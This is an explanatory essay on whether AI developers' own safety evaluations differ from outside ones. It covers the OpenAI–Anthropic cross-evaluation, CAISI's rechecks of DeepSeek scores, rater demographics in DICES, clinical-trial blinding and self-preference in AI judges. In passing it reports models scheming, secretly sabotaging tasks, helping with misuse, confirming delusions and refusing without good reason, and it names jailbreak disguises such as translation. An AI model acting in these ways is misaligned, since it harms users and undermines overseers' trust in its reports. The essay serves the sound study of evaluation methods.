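Outside evaluators often test a different version of a model than its developer does. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the safety reports available early that year and found that outsiders mainly tested models with their safeguards on, perhaps because they couldn't get any other version. Among developers, OpenAI reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards, and Anthropic tested a version of Claude that seldom refused. A developer could therefore correctly report that a model has the knowledge to help make a weapon, while an outsider correctly reports that it refuses to.

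CAISI's access to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without their external safeguards was unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers.

Outside evaluators also have less time. According to NIST, the American and British government institutes tested o1 during a limited period before its release in December 2024. A developer can test a model throughout its training. Companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders retest them, so outside findings may apply to a version no longer in use.

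Expertise can favour either side, because developers know which settings and prompts suit their own models, while outsiders may know more about a particular danger or about how people in some profession use the product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in ways its developer never considered. Of the 12 channels they examined for reporting flaws in AI systems, nine allowed public disclosure, but only three allowed anonymous reporting.

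Developers and outsiders don't test the same set of models, either. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) counted 101 outside evaluations of how Anthropic's models handle sensitive content, but only two for Baidu's. They think outsiders mostly choose popular models. Outsiders also need a developer's consent to test a model before release, and developers who expect good results may be more willing to give it. But CAISI has a mandate to assess "adversary" systems, which it may expect to do badly. An average of outside verdicts could therefore look lenient or strict just because of which models outsiders tested. Comparing two testers' verdicts on the same model avoids this problem.

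Outside evaluators' published verdicts may be a biased selection. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders who get special access usually work under confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Whether to adjust for these differences depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if outsiders took over testing under today's conditions should count their poor access as part of the effect. Access is a mediator in this case, because developers restrict it when the tester is an outsider. A regulator who plans to make developers open their systems to outsiders needs to estimate the effect of independence when both sides have equal access.

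The boundary between the groups isn't always clear. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes the institute's tool for simulating realistic workplaces, which is built on Petri, a testing program from Anthropic. A flaw in Petri could therefore mislead both organisations in the same way. Developers and outside evaluators also publish together. Researchers from Anthropic and the British institute contributed to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes cases of leading models sabotaging code or assisting fraud.

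### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and compared the results with those of its own models. The exercise covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) published its findings in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* is an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its tests.

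| Tester | Behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obeying the system prompt when a user argues against it | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude models gave fewer wrong answers but refused far more often |
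| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about a task or sabotaging it | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or Claude |
| Anthropic | Confirming a user's delusions | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Reporting crimes to outsiders unasked | Most frequent in Opus 4, by a small margin |
| Anthropic | Refusing without good reason | Most frequent in o3, at about 4% in extreme cases |

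Each company's results favoured the other's models in some areas. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the behaviours it examined, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at obeying the system prompt. Each company also found that the other's models refused too often, but in different situations.

The factual questions show how a tester's values can decide the ranking. The Claude models refused up to 70% of these questions. On one of the two tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers when they did answer. Suppose that this ratio is one to one. A model that refuses 70 of 100 questions then gives 15 right and 15 wrong answers, and a model that answers everything gives 50 of each. If a wrong answer costs c times as much as a right answer is worth, the scores are

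15 − 15c for the cautious model and 50 − 50c for the other.

The cautious model scores higher whenever c is greater than 1. A medical advice service would probably set c high, while a quiz app might set it close to zero. OpenAI also points out that the question writers chose these questions to be difficult for ChatGPT, which may have raised the error rates of OpenAI's own models. With web access, all the models did very well on such questions.

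The jailbreaking results contain a clear case of differential judge error. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or by asking how people did something in the past, and used an automatic grader to score the replies. In one test, a landlord who despised babies, the elderly and people with disabilities asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of admitting this. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which openly refused to help with discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone.

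Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the errors accounted for most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini. They gave examples of the errors but not error rates for each model, so readers can't calculate corrected scores. They also noticed that Claude resisted some requests in rare languages only because it hadn't understood them, which made it look safer than it was.

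Other features of OpenAI's tests may have put its own models at a disadvantage. For the conflicts between users and the system prompt, the researchers replayed to Claude conversations that people had found by searching for ways to defeat particular OpenAI models. Claude might have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research had also developed nearly all of the 13 scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times per model and found that the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate. If the choice of scenarios raised the rate for OpenAI's models, those models may actually be less prone to scheming than Claude.

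Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations in its tests. Most of the tests also controlled the models through plain text in a way that OpenAI advises developers against, which may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. On a test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini was rather good at sabotage relative to its ability.

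### Why the exercise can't isolate the tester

The exercise looks like a crossed design, with two testers and two groups of models.

| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with OpenAI's tests | Developer testing | Outside testing |
| Anthropic, with Anthropic's tests | Outside testing | Developer testing |

Suppose that both companies had used the same tests, and write S(t, m) for the average safety score that tester t gives to company m's models, with O for OpenAI and A for Anthropic. We could then calculate

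D = [S(O, O) − S(O, A)] − [S(A, O) − S(A, A)].

The first bracket is how far OpenAI's models lead when OpenAI does the testing, and the second is how far they lead when Anthropic does. A real difference in safety would appear in both brackets and cancel out, leaving the combined amount by which the two testers favour their own models. For example, if all the models deserve a score of 90 and each company adds 5 points to its own, then D = (95 − 90) − (90 − 95) = 10.

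But the companies used different tests, so the tests' effects on the scores don't cancel. In the same example, suppose each company had built its tests around weaknesses it had already found in its own models, and this lowered those models' scores by 5 points. All four scores would be 90 and D would be 0, although both companies were still favouring themselves. The actual tests also measured different behaviours, so it isn't clear how to subtract one company's scores from the other's. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom," as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

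To separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the test, each company would have to run both sets of tests on both groups of models. That would cover eight combinations of tester, test set and model group instead of four. Anthropic has released materials from its evaluations, so OpenAI or anyone else could do part of this. Even the full design would compare only two testers, which compete with each other. A competitor is independent of the developer but still has a stake in the result, because it gains customers if its rival looks bad. In this exercise, though, both companies also knew that they were about to publish results on each other's models.

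### Rerunning developers' scores

A simpler way to check a developer's result is for someone else to repeat the test on the same model. Developers seldom rerun the rival models in their own comparisons. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 randomly sampled technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight reran the competing models under a single set-up, while 22 copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. Copying scores confounds differences between models with differences in how they were tested. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

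DeepSeek's results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI mostly did not repeat DeepSeek's tests, so the gap may not mean that DeepSeek exaggerated. CAISI reports reproducing only one of DeepSeek's scores, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it confirmed the developer's result. The following scores all come from CAISI's own testing.

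| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public version (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
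| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |

CAISI says that DeepSeek's report did not include the first three benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by an average of 16 points on those three and led by less than a point on the other six. Without those three, CAISI's own scores give some support to DeepSeek's claim that V4 is level with Opus 4.6. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests, and little from who ran them.

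DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that made its model look good, or trained the model on material resembling well-known public tests. The three additional benchmarks may also require skills that the model lacks. CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results, so it can't have picked the tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst. But it built two of the three itself, and like any tester it had to decide which skills to include.

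An outside evaluator may get a lower score than the developer on the same benchmark even if the developer didn't cheat. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the software around the model and the limit on how much text the model can process. Three government institutes, none of them a developer, also got different scores from one model on one mathematics test.

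*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) isolates the effect of the judge by keeping the replies fixed. GPT-5.4 had graded ten models, including itself, on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 then regraded the stored replies of the other nine models, including GPT-5.4's, on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 percentage points higher when it judged itself, and it came first under both judges. Self-judging therefore made little difference on these tasks, but some of them were true-or-false questions, which leave a judge much less discretion than the landlord's request did.

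### What many studies of sponsorship found in medicine

With a handful of comparisons, we can't tell whether a developer's stake in the result makes a difference. Medicine has had the same problem with drug companies that pay for trials of their own products, but it has far more studies to draw on. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For harmful side effects, the confidence interval was 0.64 to 2.93,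 which is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Sponsored trials differ from others in more than who pays. Companies may fund trials of the most promising drugs, which should succeed more often, and the drug's prospects would then be a confounder. Companies may also compare their drug with a placebo or a low dose of a rival drug, where other researchers would have chosen a stronger competitor. If a company chose the weak comparison because it wanted a good result, that choice is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide one of the ways sponsorship affects results.

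Lundh and colleagues also compared how carefully the two kinds of studies were conducted. They found no difference on most standard checks, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader who checked only the conduct of the trials would therefore have missed whatever made the sponsored results more favourable. Similarly, CAISI reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 but reached a different conclusion with other tests. Someone checking a developer's safety claim should ask which tests the developer ran, which it left out, and whether it ran them properly.

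An equivalent review for AI would need many models that both the developer and an outsider had tested for the same behaviour. Only a fifth of the reports that Türkoğlu sampled included third-party results, so few such models exist, and most would be popular ones.

### Who covers which harms

In the largest comparison so far, Reuel and colleagues assessed the coverage and detail of evaluations in 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each report or source on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A subject got 0 points if the document contained no evaluation of it and up to 3 if the evaluation was detailed. Developers averaged 0.77 and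 outsiders 2.64.

The gap exaggerates how much less detailed developers' evaluations are. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper about bias entered the sample because it evaluated bias. Developers' reports entered because they accompanied a model, and they scored 0 on every subject they left out. If both groups wrote evaluations worth 2.6 points but developers covered only 30% of the subjects, developers would average 0.78, almost exactly the published figure. This difference in selection doesn't explain the whole gap, because few developers' reports reached the highest level of detail on any subject. The gap persisted for all seven subjects in a regression analysis, but no regression can correct for the different ways the two groups of reports entered the sample.

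The study is better evidence that developers leave many subjects out. In ten interviews, developers' staff gave some of the reasons. One said that companies often evaluate social impacts only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business figures or is required by regulation, and described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Reuel and colleagues didn't judge whether the evaluations were sound, so a detailed outside study could still be wrong. They also left out joint work with bodies such as the British institute, because it mostly concerns other dangers, such as biological weapons.

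### Who pays the outsiders

Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator that publishes a harsh verdict may fear losing early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues compare this dependence to financial auditing, where the scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. The term "third party" therefore covers very different degrees of independence, from a government institute with its own budget to a contractor working for the developer.

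Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Many of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models or promote auditing, so they have an interest in demand for such work. The facts they report about access and contracts are still useful, but their case for more auditing deserves the same scrutiny as a developer's case for its own tests.

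### The case for developer testing

Developers can test things that outsiders rarely see. They can examine a model before its safety training is finished, compare it with a version that seldom refuses, and change the training when they find a problem. They can also test models they use only inside the company, which an evaluator with a customer's access couldn't test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model can cause harm even if the public never gets to use it.

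Some facts are available only from the developer. Outsiders can measure how a chatbot treats different groups, but they can't find out what the company paid the workers who labelled its data. Only 8% of the developers' reports in the survey by Reuel and colleagues mentioned those workers' conditions, and outside researchers had published almost nothing on the subject. Requiring developers to disclose this information might fill the gap, but replacing them with outside testers wouldn't.

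Developers also publish results that embarrass them or help their competitors. When OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher than Claude at resisting jailbreaks, its researchers read the replies by hand and reported that most of the gap came from their own grader. A company may be more careful when it knows a rival will read the report, so this example doesn't show how it behaves when nobody is checking.

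An evaluation can also combine a developer's access with an outsider's independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In such a review, the developer runs the tests and the reviewer examines the evidence and reasoning behind the developer's conclusions. The reviewer can then ask for a test the developer left out, provided the contract allows the reviewer to publish the answer.

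## Human rater groups and blinded assessment

Developers and outside testers use human raters to decide which of a model's replies are harmful and to check AI judges' verdicts. If one developer hires raters in India and another hires them in the US, a difference in how often their models' replies are rated harmful may come from the raters. Researchers therefore study whether groups of raters judge differently, but those comparisons also have confounders.

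Two rater groups may have rated different items, and a group that received more harmful conversations will look stricter even if both groups would rate each conversation the same way. The groups may also differ in traits other than the one being compared. Older raters might have less education than younger ones, speak a different first language, read more carefully or come from a different recruitment agency, and any of these could explain why they flag more replies.

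### Giving everyone the same conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. One part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, and 123 people in the US each rated the chatbot's last reply in all of them. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater's verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question. Most such datasets have only three to five raters per conversation.

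Every rater in DICES-350 rated every conversation, so differences between conversations can't explain a difference between rater groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed a larger dataset in which that explanation is harder to rule out. The dataset combines three rounds of ratings and covers 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In the first round, the mix of American and Indian raters varied from one conversation to the next. In the second, each conversation had equal numbers of raters from the two countries. The third round was DICES-350.

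To adjust for who rated what, Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which in simplified form is

rating = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε.

Here αᵢ is rater i's general tendency to see danger, γⱼ is how dangerous conversation j looks to raters in general, and the Xs are characteristics such as gender and age. The largest estimated differences were between rounds of data collection. We can't tell what caused them, because the third round had new conversations, a different recruitment plan and no Indian raters.

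Groups of raters who judge the same items can still differ in other ways, such as age. Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit ten people for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. This would have prevented age from confounding comparisons of ethnic groups, but they ended up with 56 people in the youngest age group and 31 in the oldest. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) gives a breakdown in which 18 of 25 White raters but only 5 of 23 Black raters belonged to the oldest group. A comparison of White with Black raters would then partly compare older people with younger ones. However, the breakdown may contain errors, since it lists 42 people in the oldest group rather than 31. Even recruiting equal numbers for every combination would not have balanced education or how carefully people worked.

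### Removing unreliable raters

After the work was finished, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters as unreliable, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed a larger share of raters from some groups than from others.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
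| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

The numbers are small, so chance could explain some of this. If the removed raters were careless, keeping them would have biased the comparison of men with women, because raters who click "no" without reading look lenient, and more of them would have been men.

Removing raters can also create a difference between groups. Someone who sincerely thinks that none of the replies is unsafe will give every conversation the same label. Suppose that a younger and an older group have 50 raters each, and that in both groups 40 people flag 35% of conversations and ten sincerely flag only 5%. Both groups flag 29% on average. A quality check then removes people who rarely flag anything and also work fast. If all ten lenient raters in the younger group are fast readers, but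 only two of those in the older group are, the younger group's average rises to 35% and the older group's to 30%. The younger group now looks stricter, although the groups had the same opinions. Staying in the sample is a collider because it depends on both a rater's opinions and their reading speed, which is linked to age in this example.

For their combined dataset, Homan and colleagues also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. This criterion is risky in a study of disagreement because it can remove the raters with the most distinctive views. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error. They published the removed raters' answers so that other researchers can run any group comparison with and without them.

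### How much the groups differed

Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed the 104 raters who remained. They asked whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders, using

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it.

An index of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference to agreement. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. To test significance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving each person's answers intact, and checked how often random groups had results as extreme as the real ones.

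| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age was significant on its own. The indices in the last five rows were significant, but only the one for White men stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. White men answered "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often among all raters. But only nine White men and nine Asian women remained in the sample, so these results may not hold for other people in the same groups.

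Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did. They may have shared a view of what is safe, but they may also have worked more carefully, since careless mistakes lower agreement and none of them had failed the quality check.

How the groups compare also depends on the measure of agreement. White raters tied with Asian raters for the lowest agreement of any ethnic group on Krippendorff's alpha, but they agreed significantly more than the other groups when agreement was measured as the average share of a group that chose its most popular answer. People who nearly always answer "safe" will often give the same answer, but alpha discounts the agreement they would reach by chance.

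Homan and colleagues studied how often people rated a reply unsafe, rather than how much they agreed. Ethnicity and gender made little clear difference separately, but some combinations did. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". When the effects of other characteristics were allowed to vary by ethnicity, the share of variation explained by the measured characteristics rose only from 28.1% to 29.7%. Age had a strong effect, but its direction is unclear, because the paper's text describes fewer "safe" ratings from older people and a figure caption describes fewer "unsafe" ones.

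Groups can still disagree sharply about a particular reply. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote would have flagged the reply only among the Black raters. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical.

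### Experts and the crowd

DICES-350 also contains a safety label for every conversation, given by one in-house expert and verified by a pool of five. The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed about 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse.

The experts were stricter, but we can't attribute that to expertise alone. They write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, so they may apply the company's policy where other people apply their own sense of danger. The two groups' verdicts also came from different procedures. If 40% of the crowd flagged each conversation, a majority vote would flag none of them, however worried that minority was. The same answers would have made the crowd look stricter under a rule that flagged a conversation whenever a third of the raters objected.

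The in-house experts flagged more than the crowd did, although they were presumably more involved with the product. This is some evidence that involved people are not always lenient. But the experts' training could have made them stricter by more than their involvement made them lenient, and no independent labels exist to show which group was right.

### When doctors know the treatment

Some clinical trials come closer to isolating the effect of an assessor's expectations because they had both blinded assessors and assessors who knew each patient's treatment judge the same outcome in the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed such trials three times, each time for a different kind of outcome.

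The review of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed, is Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure with the new treatment divided by the odds with the old one. They did this once from each assessor's verdicts and compared the two:

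ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors.

A ratio below 1 means that unblinded assessors judged the new treatment more favourably than blinded assessors did. The average was 0.64. If the old treatment fails in half of patients and blinded assessors find a failure rate of 44% with the new one, then at the average ratio unblinded assessors would find a rate of about 34%.

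The second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), covers scores such as the severity of an illness. The third, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), covers the time until an event, such as a broken bone healing. It compares hazard ratios, which are based on how quickly events occur in each group.

| Outcome | Trials | Average difference when assessors knew the treatment | 95% confidence interval |
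|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | Odds ratio 0.64 times as high | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | 16 | New treatment better by an extra 0.23 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time to event, standard trials | 7 | Hazard ratio 0.73 times as high | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Time to event, pills against a drip | 4 | Hazard ratio 1.33 times as high | 0.98 to 1.82 |

Unblinded assessors don't always favour the new treatment. The four trials in the last row, of an eye infection, compared a new oral form of a drug with its usual intravenous form, and the unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form. Perhaps they expected a drip to work better than a pill.

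The ratio of odds ratios varied from 0.02 to 14.4 across individual trials, and the unblinded assessors were more favourable to the new treatment in 15 of the 21. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct the result of a single trial, because the size and direction of its bias are unpredictable.

The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients on the old treatment, and 35% fewer among patients on the new treatment. They were lenient with both groups but more lenient with the new-treatment group, which is an example of differential judge error in human assessors.

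Reclassifying a median of 3% of a trial's patients was enough to remove the bias, and a few changed verdicts could bias a safety test in the same way. Suppose blinded raters find 10 harmful replies among 100 from each of two models, and an unblinded rater excuses three of the first model's. The first model now looks 30% less harmful than the second, although the unblinded rater agrees with the blinded ones on 98.5% of the replies. A high rate of agreement between a developer's raters and outside ones is therefore weak evidence that neither side is biased.

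### How close the comparison is

Because both assessors judge the same patients, the most obvious confounders (the patients' age, the severity of their illness and the quality of their care) are the same for both. The raters in DICES-350 likewise judge the same conversations. But these trials also vary whether the assessor knows the treatment, which is more specific than a person's age or profession.

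The assessors could still differ in other ways. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked each trial for five possible confounders: a long gap between the two assessments, different professions, different procedures, blinding that may have failed, and some patients whom only one assessor saw. All 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes had at least one. They found no clear effect of these confounders on the results, but the confidence intervals were wide.

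In the review of scores, the bias averaged 0.30 standard deviations in the ten trials where the assessors used different procedures, and 0.09 in the six where they used the same one, with a confidence interval that included zero. The difference could be due to chance. But the largest bias in the review, 1.10 standard deviations, came from a trial of a wrinkle treatment in which the treating doctor examined the patients' faces and the blinded assessors saw photographs. If photographs hide some of the improvement, the treatment will look less effective in them even if the doctor is fair.

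Comparisons between trials give less consistent results. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled both kinds of evidence for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Trials with blinded assessors against other trials | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
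| The same, adjusted for other features of the trials (one study) | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 |

Some other comparisons between trials found no effect either. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled subjective and objective outcomes and found a ratio of 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covered 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00, which hardly changed for subjective harms alone. Trials with blinded assessors may differ from the rest in size, quality and choice of outcome, so the comparison within trials deserves more weight. But trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors are unusual. Their researchers may have expected bias, in which case the average from these trials would be too high for trials in general.

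### From clinicians to safety evaluators

The reviews support the claim that knowing which group a case belongs to can bias a subjective judgment. The claim that uninvolved evaluators judge better needs a further assumption, because an assessor can know which treatment a patient received without having a stake in the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough measure of how much they wanted the new treatment to succeed. They found no significant link between involvement and bias in yes-or-no outcomes (P = 0.60) or in scores (P = 0.64), but with so few trials, they could easily have missed a real one.

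A doctor testing a new treatment usually wants it to work, whereas a developer's safety team may want its model to pass but may also take pride in finding failures before the public does. An outside tester who knows the model's name is unblinded too, and may expect a model from a certain company or country to do badly. Independence and blinding are separate safeguards, because a developer could blind its own raters by hiding which model wrote each reply, while an independent institute might leave its raters unblinded.

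The size of any bias probably depends on how subjective the test is. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average ratio was 0.55 in trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 in trials with moderately subjective ones, though this difference could be due to chance. None of the trials in the reviews of yes-or-no outcomes and scores had a clearly objective outcome, such as death. Knowing the model's name should matter less when raters judge whether its exploit ran on the target computer than when they judge whether a reply is sensitive or discriminatory, because only the second judgment is subjective.

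AI testers could check the assumption more cleanly than doctors can. They could give the same stored replies to a developer's raters and to outside raters, and show the model's name to a random half of each group. Every rater would see the same text, so no difference like the one between a face and a photograph could arise. The main difficulty is that raters may recognise a model by its style. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials with a similar problem, such as those where ceramic material on an X-ray revealed the treatment. Testers could ask the raters who weren't shown a name to guess the model, and see whether they do better than chance.

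## Matched comparisons of AI judges

An AI judge that grades its own answers resembles a developer testing its own model, except that researchers can rerun the judge thousands of times on answers they choose. A judge that ranks its own answers first may be showing self-preference, which means favouring its own output more than its quality warrants. Or it may have written the best answers, as GPT-5.4 may have done in the cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier, where another judge also ranked it first.

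### Raw win rates

The simplest measure is a judge's win rate, the share of comparisons in which it prefers its own answer to another model's. Answer quality confounds this measure, because a model that writes better answers should win more often under any judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading raw win rates can be. Open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards a judge's own family.

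The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased toward their own families' answers, although the raw figures made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the wins, with a split verdict counted as half, which was 16.0 points more than it gave the other families' answers on average. The same calculation for Yi came to −0.4 points. These figures mostly measured how well each family writes, because Qwen had written the strongest answers of the four families and Yi the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues held the answers constant and changed the judge, Qwen's and Yi's answers each did 7.6 points better under their own family's judge than under the other three.

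### Reference judgments of quality

Another way to separate quality from bias is to compare a judge's choices with people's. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) did this using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

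Human votes are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced them with the majority verdict of three AI models, which they call gold judges. Their DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is

DBG = win rate of the judge's answers according to the judge − win rate of the same answers according to the gold judges.

For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% and the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it underrated itself. Comparing its rating only with Llama's would have suggested self-preference. On a sample of 100 instructions, the gold judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

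Chen and colleagues derive the DBG score by assuming that a judge's verdict reflects an answer's true quality plus a bias towards the judge's own work. Their model has no term for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones. Such a judge would pick its own answer about half the time, so if its answers deserved to win only 10% of comparisons, its DBG score would be 40 points even with no bias. This matters for one of their main conclusions, that larger models are fairer judges. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and the 14B version only 2.1, but the smaller model may just have been guessing.

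### How matching works

Researchers can use matching to separate favouritism from guessing, by comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats another model's answers of the same quality. They first choose the characteristics on which the two groups should be alike, here the quality of the answer. They then pair each of the judge's own answers with another model's answer of the same or nearly the same quality. Next they check balance, meaning whether the matched groups are alike. Finally, they report which answers had no match and were dropped, because the result applies only to the ones that remain.

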